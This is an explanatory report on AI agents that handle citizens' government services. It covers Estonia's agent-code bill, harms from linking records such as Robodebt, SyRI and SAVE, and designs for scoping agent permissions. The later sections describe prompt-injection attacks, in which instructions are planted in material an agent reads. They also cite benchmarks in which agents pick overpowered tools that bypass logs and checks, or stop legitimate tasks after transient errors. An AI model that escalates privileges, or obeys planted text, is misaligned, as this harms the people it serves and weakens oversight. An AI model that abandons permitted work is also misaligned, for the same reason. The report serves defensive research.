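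Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism. It called the draft incomplete, contradictory and poorly prepared, warned that adopting it as written could be dangerous, and advised ministries not to approve it. No ministry had approved it by the deadline. The State Chancellery, which supports the government's work, was the only government body that approved it. The ministries' silence is hard to interpret, since 12 days may have been too little time to respond.

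Arne Ansper, a development manager at Cybernetica, told ERR that registering an agent doesn't make it secure. The agent would also need authentication and signing methods about as strong as those of an identity card, Mobile-ID or Smart-ID. If its security were weaker and people gave it broad powers, an attacker could target the agent instead of the card, and the whole system would be less secure. Cybernetica developed technology that Smart-ID uses, so it has a commercial interest in strong authentication, but the argument holds regardless.

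Vahtras replied that the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, and would not give agents identities of their own. This answers those who feared that Estonia was creating digital persons, but not Ansper's objection. A municipality that receives an agent code still has to establish that the request comes from the agent registered under it. Ilves's own description of the personal code as an address and not a lock supports Ansper. If he is right, an agent code in the same format wouldn't prove who sent the request either.

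The code also works only if people use it. An agent that logs in with the parent's card and PIN would look like the parent, whether or not the parent had registered a code. Estonia would have to make using the code easier than sharing a login, or require the companies that sell agents to use it.

Estonia's data protection regulator has questioned what an entry in the register could prove, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent’s leash in the receiving system*. ComplexDiscovery also describes an Estonian working group's paper, which argues that an agent's limits belong in the systems that receive its requests. In the formula, this means relying mostly on the department's policy. That is sensible, since a department can't inspect the parent's agent but can refuse its requests. The department still needs the mandate to know what the parent wanted.

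Estonia's cabinet approved the bill on 12 November 2026. Teige (2026) reports in *Estonia's Code for AI* that it would amend the Public Information Act. The stated aim is to distinguish a person's actions from their agent's and to keep the agent's actions safe, controllable and tied to a particular person. *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (Деловые ведомости, 2026) reports that supporters call the plan a bold step and critics call it a PR stunt. The Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, must still pass the bill and does not appear to have done so by early December.

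Estonia is good evidence that a country can run narrow digital mandates between people for years. The same system has not yet been shown to work for agents, because the code still has no legal basis and RIA's verification project is unfinished.

### Whether agents can reach the services

Even a perfect mandate is useless if the agent can't find the service or get through its forms. The Living Library's *RADAR* describes a project by Tiago C. Peixoto, Luke Jordan and Manuel Ramos-Maqueda that tested this in 166 countries. They put live questions to AI models and had autonomous agents try to use real government services. They scored three things:

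- whether the AI could locate the service;
- whether the information it returned was specific to the country and traceable to an official source;
- whether an agent could get far enough to file an actual request.

Several governments that rank highly on the usual digital government indices did worse on RADAR, and many others did better than those rankings would suggest. This may be because the indices reward services designed for people, while an agent may struggle to use a page that a person finds easy. The researchers recommend "sovereign legibility", meaning deliberately making official content readable and usable by AI systems, and they think many of the necessary changes would be cheap.

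RADAR tests whether an agent can use a service, not whether it is authorised to. A country could score well because its online forms accept requests from anyone, including an agent with no mandate, or badly because it asks for a strong digital identity before showing the form, as a careful department should with tax records. The scores also depend on which models the researchers used, and agents are improving so fast that a service they cannot use one year may be easy for them to use the next. A government considering mandates would learn most from how many failed attempts ended at a login and how many at a confusing page, because only the confusing pages need to be redesigned.

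### Standards for agent identity

The United States is at an earlier stage than Estonia. In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the federal government, published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. NIST proposed a project to demonstrate how organisations could apply existing standards, including OAuth, and asked for comments until early April. Among other things, it asked how an agent should prove that a particular person has authorised it.

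The concept paper is a plan for a project, and NIST does not appear to have turned it into finished guidance that a department could require agents to follow. The paper also concentrates on agents that organisations run for themselves. That would help a benefits agency identify its own agent, but the agency has no control over how a parent's agent was built or secured.

Without common standards, each government may define its own types of mandate. A parent who lives in Finland and works in Estonia might need an agent that can handle both countries' definitions of a benefit claim. The EU's Once-Only Technical System has shown that connecting many countries to a common design takes a long time, even for ordinary documents.

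### The work of setting limits

The most practical objection to mandates is that few parents want to write one. A menu of 191 permissions suits an accountant, who uses it often and knows what the entries mean, but a parent with a week-old baby is likely to approve whatever appears on the screen. Whether that approval counts as free and informed is a separate problem.

The departments could publish a standard mandate for a birth, with the seven permissions in the earlier table, and let parents remove any they didn't want. This would be safer than having the agent draft the mandate. The agent already has to work out which operations the task needs, but if it had read a planted instruction, it might ask for more than the task requires. The agent could still request additions, which the parent would have to approve separately. A standard mandate brings back some of the rigidity that Ilves and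 colleagues criticise in ready-made packages, though a family with unusual needs could add a permission instead of starting again at another office.

Standard mandates would also make mistakes easier to notice. If 10,000 parents use the same seven permissions and one agent requests an eighth, the authorisation server can flag it. Unusual permissions are harder to spot if every agent writes its own list, because there is no standard list to compare them with.

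Some people can't easily give a mandate, perhaps because they have no digital identity or depend on a relative to handle their affairs. Estonia's health portal already lets an adult represent an elderly parent, and the formula can allow for this by adding the relative's mandate as another limit. A mother who has just arrived from abroad and has no personal code would still need a staffed office.

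A mandate also starts with a parent asking an agent for help, so it does nothing for a family that has never heard of the benefit. To find that family, some department would have to compare records before anyone in the family had given permission.

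## Does joining up records help or harm the people in them?

A department that compares records to find families missing out on a benefit can use the same comparison to accuse other families of claiming too much. Governments have done both. Researchers have measured some of the gains in experiments, but most evidence of the harms comes from courts and public inquiries, which look only at cases that went badly wrong. Researchers can work out what went wrong in each of those cases and whether narrower permissions would have prevented it, but they can't simply subtract the harms from the gains.

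### Unclaimed benefits

Many people never claim benefits they are entitled to, because they don't know about them or can't manage the application. The economists Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo tested both explanations in *Take-Up and Targeting* (2019). They started with about 30,000 people in Pennsylvania aged 60 or over who had public health insurance for people on low incomes but received no food assistance. The insurance records suggested that most qualified for food assistance.

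The researchers randomly assigned these people to three groups. The first heard nothing, the second received letters saying they probably qualified, and the third received the letters and an offer of phone help with the application. After nine months, 6% of the first group had enrolled, compared with 11% of those who got only letters and 18% of those also offered help.

Only part of that gain depended on sharing records. The letters added five percentage points, and nobody would have known whom to send them to without the insurance data. The other seven points came from help with the application. An agent with no access to any department's records could give much of that help, as supporters of strict separation propose.

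Letters don't always work, either. In six experiments, Elizabeth Linos and colleagues sent messages to more than a million low-income Californians who might have been missing a tax credit (*Can Nudges Increase Take-Up of the EITC?*, 2022). The messages had no detectable effect on whether people claimed it, perhaps because recipients still had to file a tax return.

Removing the last step in claiming a benefit can greatly increase the number of people who get it. Massachusetts used to choose a free health plan for poor residents who qualified but hadn't picked one. When the state stopped, enrolment fell by 33%, according to Mark Shepard and Myles Wagner's *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?* (2022), and those who missed out were disproportionately young, healthy and disadvantaged. The state had already decided that these people qualified, so the higher enrolment had come from acting on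 that decision, not from reading more records. For a family with a new baby, an agent's permission to submit the claim might therefore be worth more than its permission to search another database.

### Tell Us Once

Britain's Tell Us Once service lets people who register a death have the information passed on to the other departments that need it, which saves them from repeating the news. Civil Service Local's *A Spotlight on Tell Us Once* (2018) reports that the next of kin previously had to contact central and local government an average of seven times about one death. The service originally covered births too.

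Tell Us Once has helped more than 5.2 million families since 2011, according to a minister's answer to a parliamentary question (Sherlock, 2025, *Tell Us Once Programme*). If each family made one contact instead of seven, the service has saved about 31 million contacts. This is an upper estimate because some families still have to deal with a department afterwards, and it doesn't measure the hours saved.

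Users seem to like the service, though all the figures come from the government. The minister reported a satisfaction score of 4.6 out of 5 for the online service, and two weeks later Sherlock reported the same score as 92%. *Award winning government service achieves 98% satisfaction rate amongst customers* describes an early survey in which 98% of people called their experience of the bereavement service good.

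Tell Us Once provides little evidence about the effects of combining databases, because it sends one new fact from a citizen to the departments that need it, and no official has to search old records to find people. DWP's *Tell Us Once Privacy Statement* says the service is voluntary and users consent to the use of the data they provide. An AI agent with a limited mandate could do the same job.

### Robodebt

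Australia's Robodebt scheme produced false debts by combining two sets of records that could both be accurate. The tax office held people's annual earnings, while the benefits agency held the earnings they had reported for each fortnight on benefit, because their payments depended on fortnightly income. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the public inquiry, the Department of Human Services designed the scheme to recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year.

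1. A computer compared the yearly income in a person's tax record with the income they had reported to the benefits agency.
2. If the two didn't agree, the agency asked the person to explain.
3. If the person didn't reply or could no longer find their payslips, the system spread the yearly income evenly across the fortnights.
4. The system recalculated the benefit using that average, and the agency demanded the difference.

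Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year and nothing in the second half, for a total of $26,000. She claimed a benefit only in the second half and correctly reported that she had no earnings. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the benefit was $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar over $100 that she earned that fortnight.

| | What happened | What averaging produced |
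|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight on benefit | $0 | $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | ($1,000 − $100) × 0.5 = $450 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Debt after 13 fortnights | $0 | 13 × $450 = $5,850 |

She would owe $5,850 on paper even though both records were right. The mistake was to treat a yearly total as evidence of what she earned in a particular fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the scheme for the inquiry, explains on Austaxpolicy that averaging is especially unreliable for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. He noticed the flaw in 2017 and thought "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

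The government meant to apply the robodebt measure to more than 850,000 cases and collect over $1 billion. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* reports that the government instead settled a class action in 2020 that involved reimbursing about 430,000 debts, worth more than $720 million.

Officials had long used tax records to check benefit payments, so neither the access nor the purpose was new. Robodebt differed in what it inferred from the records and in its lack of human review. The inquiry found that officials had previously used averaging "relatively seldom, usually by agreement with the recipient", and alongside other information. It also found that Robodebt's use of averaging was inconsistent with social security law.

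Appeals did little to stop Robodebt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes people who couldn't answer the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress. Tribunals rejected income averaging in many cases, but each successful appeal cancelled one debt and left the calculation in place for everyone else. The report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme notes heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government didn't stop raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019.

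The narrow scope for the parents' income in the birth example would not have prevented any of this. It lets the agent read each parent's total income for last year, the same kind of figure that Robodebt misused. If the family benefit depended on income in the month of the birth, an agent could divide the total by twelve and repeat the mistake without exceeding its permissions.

### SyRI

In the Netherlands, the people affected often couldn't know that anything had happened to them. SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) was a legal instrument for detecting fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Several public bodies would agree on a project, often in one neighbourhood, and supply data such as residents' work, housing, debt and benefit records. A central office replaced the names with codes, combined the files and ran a risk model on them. It then restored the names of the people the model had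 flagged, and after another check the ministry could report them to the bodies involved as worth investigating.

The government kept SyRI's risk models and data secret. The Hague District Court ruled in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) that the law violated the right to respect for private life. According to Liberties' *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR*, the court ruled this way because outsiders could not see into the system or check it, and because there was a substantial risk of discrimination against people in so-called problem neighbourhoods.

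Earlier safeguards had failed. Officials ran pilots for almost a decade without a specific legal basis, and parliament passed the SyRI law in 2014 without meaningful debate, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*. When a newspaper later asked several legislators about the law, they had trouble remembering that they had been involved.

The judgment ended SyRI, and the government chose not to appeal. But the court did not make the government disclose its models or destroy the data it had already collected, according to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor de Mensenrechten et al. v. The Netherlands*.

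SyRI's main faults were that it had broad access to records and used them for a new purpose. Residents had given their data to separate bodies for separate reasons, and the project used all of it to search for suspects. The ruling did not depend on anyone having wrongly lost a benefit, so it isn't evidence of false accusations on the scale of Robodebt. The models were secret, so nobody outside the government could tell whether their inferences were any good. Officials looked at the results before acting on them, but people who didn't know a model had flagged them could not correct the data it had used.

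### American records since 2025

The American cases are more recent, and most are still in court. The earliest disputed sharing began in January 2025, before Executive Order 14243 required agencies to share data they had kept separate.

Congress created SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements) in 1986 to check the immigration status of people applying for benefits. *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), an order from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, describes how the system changed. Agencies used to ask about one person at a time, usually with a number from immigration records, so they could not normally use SAVE to check citizens born in the country. In 2025, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) connected SAVE to Social Security records and let officials submit whole lists of people, such as voter rolls.

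1. An election official uploads the voters' names, dates of birth and full or partial Social Security numbers.
2. DHS sends the list to the Social Security Administration, which compares it with its own records.
3. The Social Security Administration tells DHS which details match and whether its records list each person as a citizen, foreign-born or dead. If the official supplied only part of a Social Security number, DHS receives the full number for its own records.
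4. DHS passes the results to the official, who may have to ask a voter for proof if the records don't confirm citizenship.

The third step gives DHS more than it needs to answer the official's question. A bigger problem is that the citizenship data can be out of date. People who got a Social Security card before they became citizens don't have to report the change until they want a new card or claim a benefit. In *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia cites internal documents showing that DHS knew this could produce false results.

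The Washington Times (2026) reports evidence that officials cancelled the registrations of valid voters who hadn't answered follow-up questions, and that a quarter of the voters flagged in Travis County, Texas, had already proved their citizenship. As in Robodebt, people had a chance to explain, but officials counted a failure to reply against them.

NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) gives the government's own figures: more than 65 million voters checked and 28,635 flagged as potential noncitizens, or about one in 2,270. When a system flags so few people, even a tiny error rate can make a large share of the flags wrong. If it wrongly flagged one voter in 10,000, it would make about 6,500 mistakes, or 23% of the flags.

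In June 2026, the district court set aside the new version of SAVE for violating the Social Security Act, the Privacy Act and the rules on how agencies make decisions. DHS had launched it in May 2025 and published the required notice only at the end of October. The appeals court refused to suspend the ruling, but the Supreme Court suspended it on 25 September 2026, partly because it blocked individual checks that the law permits shortly before an election. The government can therefore use the system while the appeal continues, although the Supreme Court has not finally decided whether the system is lawful.

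A court ruled that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, broke the law in a much simpler exchange. Under an agreement between the agencies, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked in 2025 for the addresses of up to 1.28 million people. The law requires the requesting agency to first supply the person's name and address, so that it can obtain tax records only about someone it has already identified, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*. But the IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, according to Raymond (2026), in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*. A judge quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Members of Congress tell court IRS unlawfully gave ICE bulk addresses* said that ICE could have entered "Don't Care 12345"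 and still received an address.

The IRS disclosed 47,289 records to ICE before a court stopped it, and the district judge counted about 42,695 violations. On 8 September 2026, the appeals court upheld the block and criticised the lack of individual review. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* reports that the ruling is preliminary and that the judges found the procedure likely to be unlawful. In a separate case in February, the D.C. Circuit (2026) held that the IRS must disclose addresses when it receives a valid request, so the law does not rule out sharing data for this purpose altogether.

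The IRS's experience should worry people who want each department to check requests for its own data. The IRS kept its own database and checked every request before answering, as they recommend, but its software checked only whether a field contained the right number of digits.

In other cases, the access itself was the alleged harm. On 20 October 2026, a federal court in New York ruled that the Office of Personnel Management had broken the Privacy Act by disclosing millions of federal employees' records to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team first led by Elon Musk. Trujillo's *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (2026) reports that the office has since withdrawn the access and that the court will decide on a remedy later. Withdrawing access does not delete copies already made. Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access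 sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want any copies that DOGE staff still hold to be deleted.

Courts have been less willing to stop access while a case is under way. In April 2026, the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, lifted limits on DOGE's access to Social Security data because the organisations suing had not shown that irreparable harm was likely (Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal*, 2026). The government had already conceded in January that DOGE associates may have accessed sensitive data improperly (Government Executive's *Appeals court clears the way for DOGE to access Social Security data*, 2026). A New York judge used similar reasoning in refusing to block a plan to share aid recipients' information with DHS and other agencies (Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of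 Aid Recipients' Info*). Neither decision settles whether the sharing is lawful, and the data may be in use for a year or more before a court rules on that.

### Which limits would have prevented the harm

The limits in an agent's scope would have had very different effects in the four cases where departments combined or passed on records.

| Limit | Robodebt | SyRI | SAVE | Tax addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
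| One data item instead of a full record | No: one yearly total was enough to create a false debt | Partly: the model would have had less to combine | Partly: DHS would not have received full Social Security numbers, but the citizenship data would still be outdated | No: ICE wanted only the address |
| Only people with an open case | No: the people affected had all claimed benefits | Yes: it would have ruled out searching a neighbourhood | Partly: it would have stopped checks of whole voter rolls, but not errors about new voters | Yes, if the IRS had verified each case |
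| Only the purpose for which people gave the data | No: income checks were already part of running the benefit | Yes | Yes, for the Social Security data | Yes, but the law allows exceptions |
| Permission to read but not to decide | Yes, if an official had then checked the fortnightly income | No: SyRI only flagged people | No: SAVE only flagged voters | No: the disclosure was itself the harm |

Limiting the data fields is probably the easiest of these for a computer to enforce, but it would have prevented the least harm. Limiting access to the records of people with an open case would have prevented more, because it rules out searches through everybody's records. That limit fits an agent that helps one family at a time, but it would also rule out the Pennsylvania letters, which went to people who hadn't applied for anything.

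If departments had been barred from taking away money or a right just because someone failed to reply, they would have had to find real evidence for many of the Robodebt debts and the cancelled voter registrations. This rule would have helped where limits on access could not. It restricts what a department may conclude, so it cannot be written into an access token. American computer-matching rules already work much like this for federal benefits.

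In all of these cases, the government that wanted the data also decided how far the permission went. Requiring a mandate from each citizen would have prevented SyRI's searches and the disclosure of addresses to ICE, since hardly anyone would have agreed to them. But no government asks suspects for a mandate, so any state that wants to detect fraud will keep another way to get the records, and strict rules for citizens' agents don't restrict that access.

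### What people will accept

In the Pew Research Center's *How Americans View Data Privacy* (2023), 71% of American adults said they were concerned about how the government uses the data it collects about them, up from 64% in 2019. The survey predates the disputes over DOGE and SAVE. Its question covers uses as different as paying a benefit and surveillance, so it gives little guidance on whether the tax authority should answer a query from the benefits agency.

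People answer differently when a survey describes a specific exchange of data. For *Measuring Privacy* (2016), Kirsten Martin and Helen Nissenbaum asked people to judge short descriptions of data sharing that varied who received the data and what they used it for. These details strongly affected whether people thought the exchange was appropriate, even for information they considered sensitive. A parent might therefore be happy for the benefits agency to receive their income but object strongly to an immigration agency receiving their address, although the address seems less private.

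Millions of families have chosen to use Tell Us Once, which is also evidence of what people accept. But they chose it for a purpose they understood, so their choice is weak evidence of how people would feel about automatic matching that they couldn't refuse.

### Evidence that would settle the question for agents

None of these cases involved an AI agent that handled a citizen's own request. A government could test one by randomly assigning new parents to one of three versions of the same agent. The first would explain the process and help with forms, without access to any records. The second would receive only narrow answers from departments, such as "below the limit". The third could read the records. Researchers would compare how many families received everything they were entitled to, how long it took, how many faced a wrongful refusal or debt, and how quickly a department corrected it.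 If the version with narrow answers did as well as the one that read the records, it would be hard to justify the wider access.

The trial would have to be large to detect rare harms. If researchers find no serious errors in *n* cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 3,000 families without a serious error, the rate could still be about one in 1,000. In a country with 600,000 births a year, that would be about 600 families a year.

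Researchers would also have to look for people who never joined the trial. If parents began to avoid registering births, or workers stopped filing tax returns, because they feared where the data would go, the results for participants could still look excellent. Researchers could detect such avoidance by comparing birth registrations and tax returns, especially among immigrants, before and after a new exchange began.

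No trial can measure the risk that a later government will use the same connections for another purpose. SAVE ran for almost 40 years before officials opened it to searches of entire voter rolls. The best evidence would be a history of many such systems that records how often governments widened access after launch and whether a new use required a new law or only a change of settings.

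## Can an agent be held to the permissions its task needs?

Researchers would learn little from a trial that compared narrow and wide access if the agents with narrow access could get around their limits. This problem arises under all four positions, whether a central team, a department or a parent sets the limits. Some system must turn the parent's request into a list of permissions and then refuse every call outside that list, even after an attacker has misled the agent. Ordinary software can refuse calls reliably, but working out the list is harder because a request like "sort out everything for the baby" doesn't specify which permissions the agent needs.

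### Five places to set a limit

A system can restrict an agent's tools, meaning the operations available to it, at five levels. Each level leaves a gap that the others have to cover.

| Level | What it limits | In the birth example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Which tools the agent sees | Seven of the 100 operations | The agent can use all seven at any time and for any family |
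| Timing | When the agent may call a tool | It may submit the claim only after the parent signs the declaration | The claim could concern the wrong child |
| Arguments | The details the agent fills in for a call | It may ask only about this parent's income for last year | The tax authority might return the whole tax record |
| Returned data | How much information comes back | One total, or only "below the limit" | The agent could copy the answer into the wrong form |
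| Sub-agents | What a helper agent inherits | An agent that looks for nurseries gets the two childcare operations and no income data | Several helpers could each apply for a place |

The tool list is the easiest limit to enforce, since an agent can't call a tool it doesn't have. But an agent can do harm with a single tool. The gym's agent used a cancellation tool to remove a stranger from a class, and it might well have needed that tool for its own user's bookings. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited some of the software frameworks that developers use to build agents. The frameworks controlled which tools an agent had but did not, by default, check whether each call was authorised. A department that buys an agent built this way has to add those checks itself.

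Other software edits an agent's calls to tools. *ToolMinimize* (2026) describes a program that intercepts each call and removes personal data the tool doesn't need. For instance, it might delete a parent's income from a childcare application. The program was tested on 90 scenarios, but the test used fixed rules to imitate the habits of four language models instead of running the models, so it is weak evidence of how the program would handle a real agent.

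*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that sets a ceiling on permissions for the whole task before the agent has read any outside text. Each sub-agent can receive only permissions within that ceiling. In the birth example, a line planted in a nursery's description would come too late to raise the ceiling, but it might still lead the main agent to give a sub-agent more of the seven operations than it needed.

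### Turning a request into permissions

A system that enforces limits outside the model puts a program between the agent and its tools. When the model proposes a call, the program checks it against a set of rules and either passes it on or blocks it. The check is ordinary code, so it gives the same result every time, and text in a nursery's description can't change that result. The protection is only as good as the rules, and three recent designs differ in who or what writes them.

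*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves most of the writing to a language model. In the birth example, Progent would work as follows.

1. A model reads the parent's request and writes the initial rules, before the agent has opened any records.
2. The program refuses any call that no rule allows.
3. When the agent learns something new, the model can propose a change to the rules. After the parent chooses a nursery, for example, it might limit the application to that nursery.
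4. Another program, called an SMT solver, works out whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones refused. If they wouldn't, the change takes effect automatically. If they would, it needs approval.

An attacker might fool the model in the third step, but the solver would still detect that the rules allowed more than before. The protection then depends on who approves the change. In the researchers' tests, only 6% of changes needed approval.

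MiniScope, another design from 2025, starts from the agent's plan. According to the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), it selects permissions that cover the plan, and a go-between holds the login details so that the agent never has them. MiniScope gives each permission a weight and uses a standard optimisation method to find the set with the lowest total weight. If "read total income" has a weight of 1 and "read the full tax record" has a weight of 5, a plan that needs only the total gets the first permission.

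Sometimes a task has no single smallest permission. Suppose the agent could get the family's address from either the population register or the tax authority. Neither permission includes the other, so the choice depends on the weights that somebody assigned to them. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope's developers don't discuss whether more than one set of permissions could have the lowest total weight.

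An agent may also choose a plan that requires more permissions than its task does. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent preparing a report could either process approved records locally or send a larger dataset to an outside service. Every permission in the second plan may be necessary for that plan, even though the report doesn't require the extra disclosure. Zhou and Zhang therefore want agents to look for a plan that fits within their existing permissions before asking for more.

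*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes PAuth, a design in which each department works out its own rules. The parent signs the text of the request, and each department's language model translates it into a short program. Ordinary code then derives the exact call the department should expect. In one example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a credit card balance from a bank account. The card company signs a statement that the balance is $1,200, so the bank expects a payment of $300 to the card company. It asks the user before accepting $301 or a different recipient.

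For a benefit claim, the tax authority would sign the parent's income figure and a description of its source. The agent would take the figure to the benefits agency, which could detect any change. An ordinary permission can't specify the figure in advance, because nobody has looked it up yet.

| Design | What writes the rules | What checks each call | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A language model, with fixed rules from people if they want them | A program between the agent and its tools | The model's rules and the decisions to widen them |
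| MiniScope | An optimisation program that fits permissions to a plan | A go-between that holds the login details | The plan and the cost of each permission |
| PAuth | A language model at each department | Each department | The wording of the request and every department's translation |

PAuth is the closest match for people who want each department to check every request, but it reduces privacy because every department involved receives the user's whole request. A mother who writes that she has left her partner and needs help with the baby would also be telling the tax authority about the separation. Sharma and colleagues regard this as unavoidable because a department can't check an agent against a task it hasn't seen. The mother could sign a separate sentence for each department, but then someone would have to split her request correctly.

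Even correct rules can lose their detail on the way to the department. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send one summary to one person. The system records this correctly but then issues a token that only grants permission to send mail, and the mail service accepts it for any recipient. In the birth example, the rules might allow an application to one nursery while the token merely says "childcare.apply". A safe system has to satisfy this condition:

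**what the tokens and checks allow ⊆ what the parent approved**

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. A system can meet this condition by refusing everything, so meeting it doesn't show that the agent can finish the task.

### Narrow permissions and false refusals

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) provides the best measurement of both sides. Noyan used 600 written tasks for an invented company with six departments, each task labelled with which of 15 permissions it needed. A small language model learned from 500 of them and then predicted the permissions for the other 100.

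Noyan gave the riskiest permissions three points each and the others two or one, so an agent with all 15 had 31 points. Limiting agents to their department's role removed 27.9% of the points. Adding the model's prediction for each task raised the reduction to 84.4%, leaving about 4.8 points per task, of which only about half a point was for permissions the task didn't need. Roles like the "birth of a child" role on a central platform might limit agents more closely than those in the study, because they are written for one kind of task instead of a whole department.

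However, the score also counts removing a necessary permission as a success. The combined system withheld at least one necessary permission in 23% of tasks. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should do this in fewer than 10% of tasks, and that at least 90% of the permissions it granted, averaged across the 15 types, should be necessary. No setting met both conditions.

A more permissive model withholds necessary permissions less often but grants unnecessary ones more often. At the same settings, the small model withheld a necessary permission in 21% of tasks and granted an unnecessary one in 23%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, withheld a necessary permission in 11% of tasks and granted an unnecessary one in 42%.

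Small error rates add up when a task has several steps. If a system wrongly refused each of the seven operations 3% of the time, and the errors were independent, about 19% of families would have at least one operation wrongly refused. Some of them might miss a deadline for the benefit. Staff who repeatedly have to fix these errors would have a reason to grant agents wider permissions, which would undo the security gain.

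Departments can avoid much of this guesswork for common events by using standard mandates. The mandate for a birth lists the same seven permissions for everyone, so no model has to predict them. A model would be needed mainly for families whose situation doesn't fit the list, so those families would face most of the false refusals.

Better models may not remove all these errors, because some permissions are too broad. In Noyan's data, one permission to read a database that held both harmless and sensitive information accounted for a quarter of all unnecessary grants. Noyan concludes that splitting up such permissions would help more than improving the model. In government, the departments would have to split them, because a model can't grant access to just one income figure if the tax authority only offers the full record.

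### Agents that choose more power than they need

An agent can also make poor use of the permissions it has. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios. Each gave the agent one task and six tools, all of which could complete it. Three were ordinary and three had more power than the task required. In one scenario, the agent had to change an employee's manager. It could use the normal personnel system, which keeps a log and notifies people, or write directly to the database and bypass the checks.

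Each ordinary tool failed on the first attempt with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted how often an agent used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios.

Errors were the main trigger for choosing a powerful tool. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose one straight away in only five scenarios, in another 13 after trying one ordinary tool, and in 35 more after trying two. This matters for tasks that cross departments, because an agent that depends on more systems will more often find one of them unavailable.

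The 63 scenarios about government work gave similar results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool too early in 3.2% of them and GPT-5.2 in 4.8%, compared with 33.3% for Qwen3.5-397B and 34.9% for DeepSeek-v3.2, both from Chinese companies.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) repeated the scenarios with eight models in October 2026. The original score does not count cases where an agent tries each ordinary tool once and then uses a powerful one. Every ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt, so the powerful tool was unnecessary. Some models score much worse when these cases are counted.

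| Model | Powerful tool too early, original study | Powerful tool at any point, repeat | Finished without one, repeat | Finished without one, with labels and an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 7.9% | 11.9% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 16.0% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 62.9% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 77.2% | 18.8% | 51.1% |

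For the last column, the researchers labelled each tool with its level of power and told the agent to use the least powerful tool that would work, and to retry after an error. Labels alone mostly led agents to try the ordinary tools first and then use a powerful one anyway. Labels with irrelevant information, such as a tool's response time, didn't help.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks safest by the first two measures, but it completed only 19.9% of tasks by any means. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped. With such an agent, a parent would be safe from misuse, but their claim might not be filed. The instruction alone, which included advice to retry, raised the completion rate to 32.0%.

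General safety training doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after training them to refuse harmful requests. Both became much better at refusing, but one used unnecessary power only slightly less often, and the other's rate of doing so rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at this behavior worked better, reducing the rate for Qwen3-8B, another small model, from 64.9% to 27.0%.

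All the models in these studies are older than the best ones available in December 2026, so the exact rates may no longer apply. The models also differed widely, so a department has reason to test the one it plans to use. It can also withhold the powerful tools, since an agent with only the seven operations can't respond to an error by editing the whole register.

### Tests of defences against prompt injection

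Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the material the agent reads. Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% with no defence to 1.0%, and the agent remained about as good at its ordinary tasks. In a second set of tests, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

To imitate a careless user, the system in these tests automatically approved every request to widen the rules. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attack in the AgentDojo tests succeeded. Programs that try to recognise malicious text did much worse, missing many attacks and raising many false alarms. This supports limiting what a misled agent can do rather than relying on a filter to stop it from being misled.

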